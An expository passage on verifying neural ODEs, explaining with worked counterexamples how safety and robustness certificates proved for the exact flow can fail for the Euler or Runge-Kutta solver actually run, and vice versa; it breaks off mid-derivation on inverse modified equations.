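# Certifying a neural ODE: the exact flow or the solver that computes it

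## Neural ODEs, exact flows and numerical solvers

A neural ordinary differential equation, usually shortened to neural ODE, is a machine-learning model whose output is the solution of a differential equation. A standard neural network sends its input through a fixed stack of layers. A neural ODE instead uses a network $f$ to give the rate of change of a state $x$ at each point and time. The input $u$ is the starting state, the state evolves until a final time $T$, and the place where it ends up is the output:

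$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x(t), t), \qquad x(0) = u, \qquad \text{output} = x(T).$$

Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018) introduced the model under this name in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* and tried it on handwritten-digit classification and time series, among other tasks. Standard layers often come before and after the differential equation, such as a final linear layer that turns $x(T)$ into one score per class.

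Neural ODEs have since started to appear in controllers for physical systems and in classifiers inside automated decision pipelines, as Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel note in *TNODEV* (2026), their paper on the verification tool of that name. A good test score may not be enough there, so people ask for a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that the model stays within stated limits for every input in a given range.

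"The model" can mean two things for a neural ODE. The equation above determines $x(T)$ exactly, but a deployed neural ODE runs a numerical solver, a program that approximates the solution in finitely many steps. A statement proved about the exact solution can be false of the solver's output, and vice versa. The usual notation hides this difference. The training loss that Chen and colleagues write down equates the exact integral with a call to the solver, and *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Modeling Socio-Economic Dynamics* (2026) does the same. This shorthand is fine for fitting data, but a proof has to specify whether it is about the exact solution or the solver's output.

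### The exact flow

The network $f$ is the vector field of the neural ODE. The ODE's exact flow $\Phi_T$ maps each initial state $u$ to the true solution at time $T$, so $\Phi_T(u) = x(T)$.

For this to be a function at all, the equation needs exactly one solution for each $u$. Picard's theorem gives a sufficient condition: $f$ is continuous and has a Lipschitz constant, meaning a number $L$ with

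$$\|f(x,t) - f(z,t)\| \le L\,\|x - z\|$$

for all states $x$ and $z$ in the region of interest. The region matters. The University of Oxford's *Introduction to numerical methods for initial-value problems* (2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example $dx/dt = x^2$ with $x(0) = 1$. Its solution $1/(1-t)$ runs off to infinity at $t = 1$, although $x^2$ has a Lipschitz constant on every bounded region. A network with finite weights and activation functions such as tanh has a Lipschitz constant on the whole space, so its solutions cannot escape in this way.

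Uniqueness also means that two different starting states never reach the same state at the same time, so the flow is invertible. The flow can stretch the distance between two starting states by a factor of at most $e^{LT}$, which is finite but grows exponentially with $L$ and $T$.

The exact flow is well defined, but there is usually no formula for it. According to the University of Oxford notes, most problems of this kind have no closed-form solution, and this includes neural networks, because their activation functions make the vector field nonlinear. The exception is a linear vector field, $f(x) = Ax$ with a matrix $A$. Its flow is $\Phi_T(u) = e^{AT}u$, where $e^{AT}$ is the matrix exponential. Sayed and colleagues use such a formula in the *TNODEV* experiments on digit classifiers, because the ODE part of those classifiers is linear. For other vector fields, *When are Neural ODE Solutions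 Proper ODEs?* (Ott, Hennig and colleagues, 2020) calls evaluation of the flow intractable and describes the "effective model" as the vector field together with the numerical method that solves it.

When a neural ODE models a real system, such as a pendulum, its exact flow may differ from the system's actual motion. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) splits the total error of a simulated trajectory into the distance between the real trajectory and the exact solution of the learned equation, and the numerical error that the solver adds. Only the numerical error separates the exact flow from the solver. A certificate can therefore be correct about both the exact flow and the solver even if the learned equation is a bad model of the pendulum.

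### What the solver computes

Nearly all solvers start from the same identity. Over a short time $h$, the exact solution moves by the integral of the vector field along its own path:

$$x(t+h) = x(t) + \int_t^{t+h} f(x(s), s)\, ds.$$

The path inside the integral is the unknown, so a solver replaces the integral with something it can evaluate. Euler's method, the simplest, acts as if the rate of change at the start of the step held for the whole step. With $x_n$ for the approximate state at time $t_n$ and $h$ for the step size, one Euler step is

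$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\, f(x_n, t_n).$$

Heun's method uses an Euler step only as a scouting move. It evaluates $f$ at the start, evaluates it again at the point where Euler's method would land, and then moves from the start with the average of the two rates:

$$k_1 = f(x_n, t_n), \qquad k_2 = f(x_n + h k_1,\; t_n + h), \qquad x_{n+1} = x_n + \tfrac{h}{2}(k_1 + k_2).$$

Both belong to the Runge–Kutta family. A Runge–Kutta method with $s$ stages evaluates $f$ at $s$ points within the step and moves along a weighted sum of the results. The coefficients that set the points and the weights define the method. Euler's method has one stage, Heun's has two, and the classical method known as RK4 has four. For their digit classifier, Chen and colleagues used a solver outside this family, an implicit Adams method, which uses several earlier steps and solves an equation at each new one.

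The solver map takes the initial state $u$ to the state the solver returns at time $T$. A fixed-step solver uses the same step size $h$ for every input, so its solver map is the step formula composed with itself $N = T/h$ times. An adaptive solver chooses each step size from an error estimate computed on the current input, so different inputs can take different numbers of steps. Chen and colleagues treat this as an advantage, since the user can loosen the solver's tolerance after training to save computation. They add that changing the tolerance "changes the behavior of the network", which means that one vector field has many solver maps.

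### Local error, global error and order

How far is the solver map from the flow? Numerical analysts answer with two different errors. Kværnø (2022), in *Numerical solution of ordinary differential equations*, defines the local error as the error of a single step that starts exactly on the true solution. For Euler's method a Taylor expansion gives it directly, for one component of the state, as

$$d_{n+1} = x(t_n + h) - \big(x(t_n) + h f(x(t_n), t_n)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 x''(\xi)$$

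for some time $\xi$ inside the step. (The University of Oxford notes divide this difference by $h$. Texts differ on the point, and the exponents of $h$ shift by one between them.)

The global error is the difference $e_N = x(T) - x_N$ at the final time, after all $N$ steps. It is not simply the sum of the local errors. After the first step the solver is no longer on the true solution, so the next step starts from a slightly wrong state, and the vector field can push the wrong state and the right one further apart. For Euler's method Kværnø derives

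$$|e_{n+1}| \le (1 + hL)\,|e_n| + |d_{n+1}|.$$

The first term is the old error after one step's worth of stretching and the second is the new local error. If $D$ is a bound on $|x''|/2$, then each local error is at most $Dh^2$, and adding up the $N$ steps yields

$$|e_N| \le \frac{e^{LT} - 1}{L}\, D\, h.$$

The power of $h$ has dropped from two to one, because it takes about $1/h$ steps to reach the end.

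A method has order $p$ if its global error is at most $C h^p$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on $h$. Euler's method has order 1, Heun's has order 2 and RK4 has order 4. Halving a small step size therefore roughly halves the error of Euler's method and quarters that of Heun's.

Kværnø compares Heun's method with Euler's on the test problem $dx/dt = -2tx$ with $x(0) = 1$, whose exact solution is $e^{-t^2}$, or 0.368 at $t = 1$. Two Heun steps of size 1/2 give 0.375. Four Euler steps of size 1/4 also use four evaluations of $f$ but give 0.410, an error about six times as large.

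A solver's order describes how quickly its error falls as $h$ shrinks, but the size of the error at a given step size also depends on $C$. With $L = 10$ and $T = 1$, the factor $(e^{LT}-1)/L$ in the Euler bound is about 2,200. The true error may be far below the bound, but a proof can only use the bound.

### One Euler step is a residual block

Neural ODEs grew out of residual networks (ResNets), a common type of image classifier built from blocks that add something to their input instead of replacing it. A residual block computes $y = u + f(u)$, where $f$ is a small network. Now take a neural ODE whose vector field $f$ does not depend on time, set $T = 1$, and solve it with a single Euler step of size $h = 1$. The result is

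$$x_1 = u + 1 \cdot f(u) = u + f(u),$$

which is the residual block, with the same $f$. More Euler steps give a deeper ResNet in which every block has the same weights and multiplies its contribution by $h$.

The solver map of an Euler solver is thus an ordinary discrete network, and one can analyse it without using differential equations. This network approaches the exact flow as the steps become smaller and more numerous. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) accordingly treats the two as discrete and continuous realizations of the same dynamics in the limit of vanishing step size.

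A ResNet can differ from its corresponding neural ODE by a fixed amount, however deep it is. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (2022) gives a short example. Consider a network of $N$ blocks in which block $n$, counting from zero, adds $n/N$ to the state. In total the blocks add $(N-1)/2$. This network is Euler's method with step $1/N$ for the vector field $f(x,t) = Nt$, and the exact solution of that equation adds $N/2$ by time 1. The gap is 1/2 at every depth because the vector field grows with the number of layers. Convergence requires the weights to vary smoothly enough from one block to the next. If $f$ stays fixed while the step size shrinks, the Euler bound applies and the gap closes.

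### What a certificate proves

A safety property consists of a set of allowed inputs $X_{\text{in}}$ and a set of acceptable outputs $X_s$, and it holds if every input in $X_{\text{in}}$ leads to an output in $X_s$. For a controller, $X_s$ might be the states in which a car keeps its distance from the car ahead. Classifier robustness is a special case in which the inputs are all small perturbations of one correctly classified example, and an output is acceptable if the right class still has the highest score. In their digit experiments, Sayed and colleagues let every pixel of an image change by up to 0.5/255 of the full brightness range. Testing cannot establish such a property because the input set is infinite. When an attack fails to find a bad perturbation, *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs* (Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues, 2023) calls the input only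 "empirically robust".

A verifier covers all the inputs in $X_{\text{in}}$ at once by working with the reachable set, which is the set of all outputs they can produce. Computing this set exactly is usually infeasible, so the verifier computes an enclosure, a larger set with a convenient shape, such as a box, that provably contains it. If the enclosure lies inside $X_s$, then so does the reachable set, and the property holds. If part of the enclosure lies outside $X_s$, the check is inconclusive. For example, suppose the true outputs fill the interval from 0.2 to 0.6 and anything below 1 is safe. An enclosure from 0.1 to 0.8 proves that the model is safe, but one from 0 to 1.3 does not, even though the true outputs are the same.

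A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A sound verifier may still be incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true properties, and enclosure methods generally are. Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) state in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* that a computed output set is sound for a model $\mathcal{F}$ if it contains $\mathcal{F}(x)$ for every $x$ in the input set.

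Whether a verifier is sound depends on what $\mathcal{F}$ is. In Kværnø's test problem, with the single starting state 1, the property "the output is at least 0.37" is true of the two-step Heun solver, which returns 0.375, but false of the exact flow, which gives 0.368. A verifier that answers "proved" is therefore sound for the Heun solver but unsound for the flow. A claim of soundness is incomplete unless it states which mathematical object it covers, and it is easy to switch objects without noticing. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define the reachable set of a neural ODE by the exact solution of the equation. But when they explain soundness in prose, they write that one can "simulate" the model from any point in the input set and the result will always lie in the computed set. Simulating the model means running a solver, which their definition does not include.

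### The dispute

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2022), with their tool NNVODE, analyse the exact flow of the trained vector field. *TNODEV* (Sayed and colleagues, 2026) does the same and defines a property as satisfied when it holds for the solution map of the differential equation. Zeqiri and colleagues object that the 2022 work gets around the difficulty of adaptive step sizes by "disregarding the solver behavior", and they certify a solver instead. *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2025) bounds the error between the exact flow and the solver's output, so that a safety proof for one can carry over to the other. The only solver it treats is a single Euler step of size 1.

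## Where the flow and the solver provably disagree

Even for equations in one or two variables, the flow and the solver can differ by much more than in Kværnø's test problem, where the gap is less than 0.01. If the gap were always that small, the objection by Zeqiri and colleagues would matter little.

### Four small counterexamples

The exact flow of $dx/dt = -10x$ up to time $T = 1$ multiplies every starting state by $e^{-10}$, about 0.000045. An Euler step of size $h$ multiplies the state by $1 - 10h$. With $h = 0.25$ this factor is $-1.5$, so four steps multiply the starting state by $(-1.5)^4 \approx 5.06$. The flow therefore satisfies the property "the output is no larger in size than the input", but the Euler solver with this step size does not.

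Euler's method shrinks the state only if $|1 - 10h| < 1$, which requires a step size $h$ below 0.2. Between 0.1 and 0.2, the state shrinks but changes sign at every step. At $h = 0.1$, the first step takes every starting state to zero. The Euler error bound still holds at $h = 0.25$, but for a starting state of 1 it allows an error of about 27,500, which is too loose to predict what the solver will do.

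The error can also make the solver look safer than the flow. Let $dx/dt = x$, with starting states from 0.9 to 1, and take one Euler step with $h = 1$. The solver doubles the state, giving outputs from 1.8 to 2, while the flow multiplies it by $e$, giving outputs from 2.446 to 2.718. A verifier that is sound for the solver can prove that the output is at most 2.5, but every start above 0.92 violates this bound under the flow. With $N$ Euler steps the multiplier is $(1 + 1/N)^N$, which is 2.488 for five steps and 2.522 for six, so the five-step solver satisfies the bound and the six-step solver does not.

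In both of these examples the solver at least follows a simple pattern. A nonlinear vector field can produce much stranger behaviour. The logistic equation $dx/dt = x(1-x)$ describes growth that levels off at 1, and its flow moves every positive start towards 1 and never past it. One Euler step is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,x_n(1 - x_n) = (1+h)\,x_n - h\,x_n^2.$$

Now rescale the state by setting $y_n = h x_n/(1+h)$. Multiplying the Euler step by $h/(1+h)$ gives

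$$y_{n+1} = h x_n - \frac{h^2 x_n^2}{1+h} = (1+h)\,y_n(1 - y_n).$$

This is the logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos, with parameter $r = 1 + h$. The Euler solver and the logistic map are conjugate, meaning the rescaling turns every sequence of states of one into a sequence of states of the other. The solver therefore has the same long-run behaviour as the logistic map, up to that rescaling.

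The state $x = 1$ is a fixed point of the Euler step. Near it, a step multiplies a small deviation by the derivative $1 + h - 2h = 1 - h$. Deviations die out if $|1-h| < 1$, so the fixed point loses its stability at $h = 2$. Just above that value the solver ends up alternating between the two states

$$\frac{h + 2 \pm \sqrt{h^2 - 4}}{2h}.$$

At $h = 2.4$ the solver alternates between 0.640 and 1.193, so its output depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd. At $h = \sqrt{6} \approx 2.449$ a cycle of four states replaces this alternation. Cycles of 8, 16 and more states follow at ever smaller increases in $h$, and chaos begins at $h \approx 2.570$.

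At $h = 3$, if $y_n = \sin^2\theta$, then $y_{n+1} = 4\sin^2\theta\cos^2\theta = \sin^2(2\theta)$, so each step of the chaotic solver doubles the angle. Twenty steps turn an interval of starting states only four millionths wide into outputs that fill the whole range from 0 to 4/3. Over the same time, the flow takes any start near 0.5 to within $10^{-20}$ of 1. However good its enclosures are, a verifier for this solver cannot prove a tight bound on the output, because none exists.

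Only the product of the step size and the steepness of the vector field matters, so a steeper field gives the same Euler map with a step much smaller than 3. One example is $dx/dt = 100x(1-x)$ with $h = 0.03$.

In the fourth example, the flow and the solver disagree without any numerical error. Let $x$ be the position of a cart that moves at constant speed, $dx/dt = 1$, from $x = 0$. Euler's method with $h = 1$ returns the exact positions 0, 1 and 2 at times 0, 1 and 2. If the zone from 0.4 to 0.6 is unsafe, the property "the cart is never in the unsafe zone" holds for every state the solver computes but fails for the flow, which crosses the zone between times 0 and 1.

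A smaller step does not close this gap, because a thin enough unsafe zone can still fit between consecutive grid states. If the state never moves faster than $M$, however, it is always within $Mh/2$ of its position at the nearest grid time, so it suffices to widen the unsafe zone by $Mh/2$ on every side and check the grid states against that. If the grid states carry a numerical error, the margin has to cover it too. The gap matters for a controller that has to be safe at every moment, but not for a classifier, which uses only $x(T)$.

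### Order and folding

Some proofs about neural ODEs rely on a property that every flow has, and they use no numbers from the particular network. The solver may lack that property.

The simplest disagreement is over order. In one dimension, a flow never changes the order of two states, because two solutions would have to meet to swap places, and uniqueness forbids that. Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) conclude in *Augmented Neural ODEs* that no flow can send $-1$ to $1$ and $1$ to $-1$. When they trained a neural ODE on this task, it sent every input to zero, which minimises the squared error among the maps it can represent.

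Euler's method can swap $x$ and $-x$ in one step. For $dx/dt = -2x$ and $h = 1$, the step gives $x - 2x = -x$, while the exact flow over the same time multiplies the state by $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$ without changing its sign. Dupont and colleagues describe ResNets as solutions of a differential equation with large errors, and point out that these errors let paths jump across each other, which allows ResNets to represent more functions.

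The same restriction limits classifiers. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) gives an example with three points on a line, $-1$, $0$ and $1/2$, where the outer two belong to one class and the middle one to the other. No one-dimensional flow followed by an affine layer can classify all three correctly, because the flow keeps the middle point between the other two. Dupont and colleagues prove that, in higher dimensions, a flow followed by a linear layer cannot give one value on a ball and another on a shell around it. Such theorems hold for the exact flow of every neural ODE, but they do not apply to the same vector field under a coarse solver.

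A verifier can also use order preservation to bound the exact flow of a one-dimensional equation, but the same method may not bound the solver's output. The flow takes the interval $[a, b]$ exactly to $[\Phi_T(a), \Phi_T(b)]$, so the trajectories from the two endpoints give bounds for every start between them. For the logistic equation on $[0,1]$, the endpoints stay at 0 and 1, so the exact output stays in $[0,1]$. One Euler step with $h = 2$ also fixes 0 and 1, but it sends 0.75 to 1.125. The solver map folds the interval, so checking only the endpoints misses the largest output, which comes from the interior.

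When does an Euler step not fold? Write the step as $G(x) = x + h f(x)$ and suppose that two states $x$ and $z$ land on the same point. Then $x - z = -h\,(f(x) - f(z))$, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ gives $\|x - z\| \le hL\,\|x - z\|$. If $hL < 1$, this is possible only for $x = z$, so the step is injective: different states stay different. The same calculation gives a lower bound on how close two states can come:

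$$\|G(x) - G(z)\| \ge (1 - hL)\,\|x - z\|.$$

In one dimension, an Euler step of size $h$ is one-to-one and preserves order when $hL < 1$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the vector field. The logistic equation has $L = 1$ on $[0,1]$, and its Euler step stops being one-to-one there once $h$ exceeds 1.

The condition $hL < 1$ is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. For example, an Euler step for $dx/dt = 10x$ does not fold for any step size $h$. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* gives a sharper criterion for a single point. The Jacobian of an Euler step (the matrix of its partial derivatives) is singular exactly where $-1/h$ is an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $f$, which means that the vector field pulls states together at rate $1/h$ along some direction.

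Higher-order solvers have the same problem. On a linear vector field $f(x) = Ax$, an explicit Runge–Kutta step multiplies the state by a polynomial in $hA$, and every such polynomial has complex zeros. For Heun's method the polynomial is $1 + z + z^2/2$, with zeros at $-1 \pm i$. If $A$ is a real $2 \times 2$ matrix with eigenvalues $(-1 \pm i)/h$, the exact flow keeps distinct states distinct as they spiral towards the origin, but one Heun step of size $h$ sends every state to the origin.

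### Verifying only the boundary

Folding matters most for verifiers that check only the boundary of the input set. A flow is a homeomorphism (a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse), so it maps the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image and the interior to the interior. If the image of the boundary lies inside a safe set without holes, so does the image of the interior.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) turn this into an algorithm in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis*. It extracts the boundary of the input set, computes an enclosure of the boundary's image with any existing tool, and checks only that enclosure against the safe set. This can greatly reduce the number of pieces to process. In their example of a small invertible network with a square of inputs, they divide the boundary into 400 pieces, compared with 10,000 cells for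 the whole square. They apply the algorithm directly to neural ODEs, among other networks, reasoning that these are invertible by design.

Checking only the boundary of the input set can give a verdict that is right for the exact flow but wrong for the solver. The vector field $f(x) = (1 - \|x\|)\,x$ in the plane, which is the logistic equation in polar form, pushes every state except the origin towards the unit circle. Suppose the input set is the unit disc, the safe set is the disc of radius 1.05, and $T = 2$. The flow maps the unit disc to itself, so it is safe. One Euler step with $h = 2$ takes a state at radius $r$ to radius $3r - 2r^2$. This fixes every point of the unit circle but moves states at radius 0.75 to radius 1.125, outside the safe set. A verifier that encloses only the image of the circle will return "safe", even if it computes that image with the solver's own formula.

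Liang and colleagues note that boundary verification fails for networks that fold, and give as an example a tanh network with seven hidden neurons for which the boundary of the output set does not come from the boundary of the input set. To handle such networks, they split the input set into cells and use interval arithmetic to find cells where the Jacobian determinant cannot be zero. In their example, 31,473 of 40,000 cells passed this check, and the verifier could skip many interior cells. One could treat an Euler solver the same way, since its map is an ordinary discrete network. If $hL < 1$ at every step, the check is unnecessary and boundary verification is sound for the solver too. This argument also covers ReLU networks, where the Jacobian test fails because ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

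*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extends boundary verification from homeomorphisms to open maps, which take open sets to open sets. An open map may send part of the input boundary into the interior of the output set, but every boundary point of the output set still comes from the input boundary, which is all the proof needs. By the inverse function theorem, a smooth map whose Jacobian is nonsingular everywhere is open. For a smooth vector field $f$, boundary verification of an Euler solver with step size $h$ is therefore sound as long as $-1/h$ is not an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of $f$ at any state the solver can visit.

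### Contraction and the step size

Many robustness arguments for neural ODEs use contraction. If solutions from different starting states move closer together over time, a small perturbation of the input fades on its way to the output. A vector field is strongly contracting with rate $m > 0$ if

$$\langle f(x,t) - f(z,t),\; x - z\rangle \le -m\,\|x - z\|^2$$

for all states $x$ and $z$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For two solutions $x(t)$ and $z(t)$, the derivative of the squared distance is twice the left-hand side, so the distance falls at least as fast as $e^{-mt}$.

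For an Euler step, write $\Delta = x - z$ for the difference of the states and $\Delta f$ for the difference of their rates of change. Expanding the square gives

$$\|\Delta + h\,\Delta f\|^2 = \|\Delta\|^2 + 2h\,\langle \Delta f, \Delta\rangle + h^2\|\Delta f\|^2 \le (1 - 2hm + h^2L^2)\,\|\Delta\|^2.$$

The factor on the right is below 1 exactly when

$$h < \frac{2m}{L^2}.$$

The term $-2hm$ comes from the flow's contraction. The term $h^2L^2$ comes from moving in a straight line for too long, and it exceeds $2hm$ when $h$ is large. For $dx/dt = -10x$, both $m$ and $L$ are 10, so the limit on $h$ is the 0.2 found above.

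The limit on $h$ is much smaller if the vector field also rotates. Take a planar vector field that contracts at rate 1 and turns at 10 radians per unit of time. Then $m = 1$ and $L^2 = 101$, so Euler's method contracts only if $h$ is below 0.0198. This limit is sharp because the inequality above is an equality for this field. Over $T = 1$, the flow shrinks distances to 0.37 of their initial value, while twenty Euler steps of size 0.05 increase them by a factor of 4.1. Since $hL$ is about 0.5, the solver map is still injective and boundary verification is sound for it, even though it does not contract.

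Implicit Euler behaves differently. It evaluates the rate of change at the end of the step, $x_{n+1} = x_n + h f(x_{n+1}, t_{n+1})$, and so has to solve an equation for $x_{n+1}$ every time. Subtract this formula for two sequences of states and take the inner product with the new difference $\Delta_{n+1}$:

$$\|\Delta_{n+1}\|^2 - h\,\langle \Delta f_{n+1}, \Delta_{n+1}\rangle = \langle \Delta_n, \Delta_{n+1}\rangle.$$

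The left-hand side is at least $(1 + hm)\|\Delta_{n+1}\|^2$ and the right-hand side is at most $\|\Delta_n\|\,\|\Delta_{n+1}\|$. Hence

$$\|\Delta_{n+1}\| \le \frac{\|\Delta_n\|}{1 + hm}$$

for every step size. With $h = 0.25$ on $dx/dt = -10x$, four implicit steps shrink the state to 0.0067 of its initial size. The contraction survives, although the output is still about 150 times too large.

Implicit Euler can still contract when the flow expands. On $dx/dt = 3x$ with $h = 1$, the step solves $x_1 = x_0 + 3x_1$, so $x_1 = -x_0/2$. The solver halves the distance between any two states, while the flow multiplies it by about 20. A proof that an implicit Euler solver contracts may therefore not hold for the flow, just as a proof that the flow contracts may not hold for an explicit Euler solver. The guarantee also does not extend to every implicit method. The implicit Adams methods of order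 three and above, from the family that Chen and colleagues used for their digit classifier, have step limits.

### A published contraction certificate

Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari-Trecate (2022), in *Robust Classification using Contractive Hamiltonian Neural ODEs*, design a vector field whose flow is contractive whatever the trained weights are. In the simplified form that they use for digit classification it is

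$$f(x,t) = (J - \gamma I)\big(K^\top \tanh(Kx + b) + \kappa x\big).$$

Training sets the matrix $K$ and the vector $b$, which may vary with time. The fixed matrix $J$ rotates the state, $\kappa$ is a small positive constant, and $\gamma$ is a damping parameter. The paper's first theorem is that the flow is contractive if $\gamma$ exceeds a threshold that depends on the weights, so training recomputes $\gamma$ after each update. A second theorem bounds the sensitivity of the output to the input by a number below 1, and the paper gives this bound as the reason the model is robust.

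Both theorems are about the continuous equation, but the networks in the digit experiments are Euler solvers with $h = 0.1$ and 4, 8 or 12 steps. Zakwan and colleagues write that one chooses a step small enough to treat the computed states as samples of the continuous solution, but they give no upper bound on the step size. They leave discretizations that preserve contraction to future work.

The numbers in the paper show that the gap is real. Take their value $\kappa = 0.0004$ and let $K$ be the identity matrix and $b$ zero. For their choice of $J$, the condition on the damping becomes

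$$\gamma > \frac{\|K\|^2}{2\sqrt{\kappa\,(\kappa + \|K\|^2)}} \approx 24.995,$$

so $\gamma = 25$ satisfies the theorem. Near the zero state tanh has slope 1, and the Jacobian of $f$ has eigenvalues of about $-25 \pm i$. An Euler step with $h = 0.1$ multiplies small differences there by $|1 - 2.5 \pm 0.1i| \approx 1.5$. Eight steps multiply them by about 26, where the theorem promises a factor below 1 for the flow. It is the decay example again. The local step limit $2m/L^2$ is about 0.08, just under the step that the experiments use. More damping makes the flow contract but also makes the vector field steeper, and a steeper vector field needs a smaller step.

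These weights are hypothetical. Zakwan and colleagues do not list the trained $K$ and $\gamma$ of their digit networks, so those networks may or may not be contractive. They measured the accuracy of the Euler network itself, so their results hold either way. With eight steps, Gaussian noise of variance 0.05 lowered its accuracy from 89.0% to 86.3%, while a ResNet of the same depth fell from 97.3% to 33.0%. This is good evidence of robustness to random noise, but it does not prove robustness to every perturbation. In a separate experiment on two-dimensional data, they checked the sensitivity bound numerically and found that it held throughout training, with a step size of 0.000625, which is 160 times smaller than in the digit experiments.

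### Published invariance certificates

An invariance certificate proves that the state never leaves a set once it is inside. Huang, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *FI-ODE*, train and certify neural ODEs for this property. They describe the set as $S = \{x : V(x) \le c\}$ for a function $V$, such as a quadratic function $V(x) = x^\top P x$ whose matrix $P$ they learn along with the controller. If the vector field points inwards or along the edge everywhere on the boundary,

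$$\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x) \le 0 \quad \text{wherever } V(x) = c,$$

then no solution can get out. The verifier covers the boundary with a fine grid of points and proves the inequality in a small neighbourhood of each one. It never has to compute a trajectory, and Huang and colleagues present this as the main advantage of the method: following trajectories is expensive and covers only a finite time.

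The paper's main test is a neural network controller for a segway, an unstable two-wheeled vehicle. The certificate guarantees that the vehicle stays in the safe set even if each physical parameter is off by up to 2%, and computing it took about 55 minutes. None of the other training methods in the comparison produced a controller that could be certified to this standard. The paper also certifies 42% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, against perturbations of size 0.141 in the Euclidean norm. The certificates apply to the exact flow, and the paper does not name the ODE solver or step size used for its simulated trajectories and image predictions.

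An Euler solver can violate such a certificate at every step size. Take the vector field $f(x_1, x_2) = (-x_2, x_1)$, which rotates the plane, and let $S$ be the unit disc. The field is tangent to the circle, so the inequality holds with equality and the disc is invariant under the flow. An Euler step moves along the tangent and multiplies the distance from the origin by $\sqrt{1 + h^2}$. Every Euler trajectory that starts on the circle therefore leaves the disc on the first step, and a smaller $h$ only makes it move outward more slowly.

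A margin changes this. For quadratic $V$, let $\lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of $P$ and $F$ a bound on $\|f\|$ in $S$. Then

$$V(x + h f(x)) \le V(x) + h\,\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x) + h^2\lambda F^2.$$

If $\nabla V \cdot f \le -\mu$ for some $\mu > 0$, the step does not increase $V$ as long as $h \le \mu/(\lambda F^2)$. A certificate on the boundary alone is not quite enough, because an Euler solver usually lands slightly inside the boundary and starts its next step there. By continuity, a somewhat smaller margin also holds in a thin layer inside the boundary, and a sufficiently short step from deeper in the set cannot cross this layer. A strict certificate for the flow therefore carries over to Euler's method for all small enough $h$, but how small depends on the margin, the thickness of the layer and the speed of the vector field.

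The general robustness theorem in *FI-ODE* does require a margin, $\nabla V \cdot f \le -\bar\epsilon\, L_V L_f$ on the boundary, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the largest perturbation of the input, $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of $V$, and $L_f$ is that of the vector field with respect to the input. But a perturbation of size $\bar\epsilon$ can use up the whole margin, so the theorem then guarantees only $\nabla V \cdot f \le 0$. Euler steps can escape under that condition, as they do for the rotating field. Guaranteeing robustness to perturbations of size $\bar\epsilon$ with an Euler solver therefore requires certifying a larger margin than the theorem's.

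The image classifier's published design implies a step limit for one constraint, that the ten class scores stay non-negative and sum to 1. Huang and colleagues enforce this constraint by replacing the network's raw output with the nearest vector whose entries sum to zero and satisfy $f_i \ge -\alpha(x_i)$, where $\alpha(s) = 100\,(e^{0.02s} - 1)$. An Euler step of any size $h$ preserves the sum. It keeps score $i$ non-negative if $h\,\alpha(x_i) \le x_i$, and since $\alpha(s) \le 2.0202\,s$ for $s$ between 0 and 1, this holds for any $h$ up to about 0.495. This limit does not ensure that the state stays in the region of the correct class, which depends on the margin at the decision boundary, and that margin differs from image to image.

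## Trained models that depend on their solver

A hand-built counterexample pairs a fixed vector field with a step size too large for it. In training, the solver and step size are chosen first, and the optimizer adjusts the vector field until the solver's output fits the data. These adjustments can cancel the solver's errors, so the exact flow of the trained vector field may not fit the data even though the solver's output does.

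### One Euler step fitted to exponential decay

Take data from $dx/dt = -x$, observed at times 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each observation is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$ times the one before. Now fit a linear vector field $f(x) = ax$ with one Euler step of size 1 per observation. The step multiplies the state by $1 + a$, so the training loss is zero at

$$a = e^{-1} - 1 \approx -0.632.$$

The true slope is $-1$. The trained model reproduces the data perfectly all the same, because the error in the slope and the error of the Euler step cancel. The exact flow of the learned field has no Euler error to cancel, and from a starting state of 1 it returns $e^{-0.632} \approx 0.531$ where the data have 0.368. Better solvers approach the flow, so they also fit the data worse:

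| Solver applied to $dx/dt = -0.632x$, starting at 1 | Output at time 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 Euler step (as in training) | 0.368 |
| 2 Euler steps | 0.468 |
| 4 Euler steps | 0.503 |
| 8 Euler steps | 0.518 |
| 16 Euler steps | 0.525 |
| 1 RK4 step | 0.532 |
| Exact flow | 0.531 |

Smaller steps during training reduce the gap. With $S$ Euler steps per observation, the fitted slope is $S(e^{-1/S} - 1)$, and the flow of the learned field returns 0.455 for $S = 2$, 0.386 for $S = 10$ and 0.370 for $S = 100$.

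The gap is much worse for faster decay. If the data shrink a thousandfold between observations, one Euler step fits them with $a = -0.999$, but the exact flow of that field multiplies the state by 0.368. The fitted slope never falls below $-1$, however fast the data decay, so the flow never shrinks the state by more than a factor of $e$ per observation.

### The equation that training approximates

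Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, work out which vector field training produces in general. They assume that a true equation $dx/dt = f(x)$ generated the data, and look for a different vector field $f_h$ such that applying the solver to $f_h$ with step size $h$ gives the exact solution of the true equation. They call $dx/dt = f_h(x)$ the inverse modified differential equation.

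To find $f_h$, write it as a series $f + h f_1 + h^2 f_2 + \cdots$ and compare one solver step on $f_h$ with the Taylor expansion of the true solution. For Euler's method the comparison reads

$$x + h f_h(x) = x + h f + \tfrac{h^2}{2} f' f + \tfrac{h^3}{6}\big(f''(f,f) + f'f'f\big) + \cdots,$$

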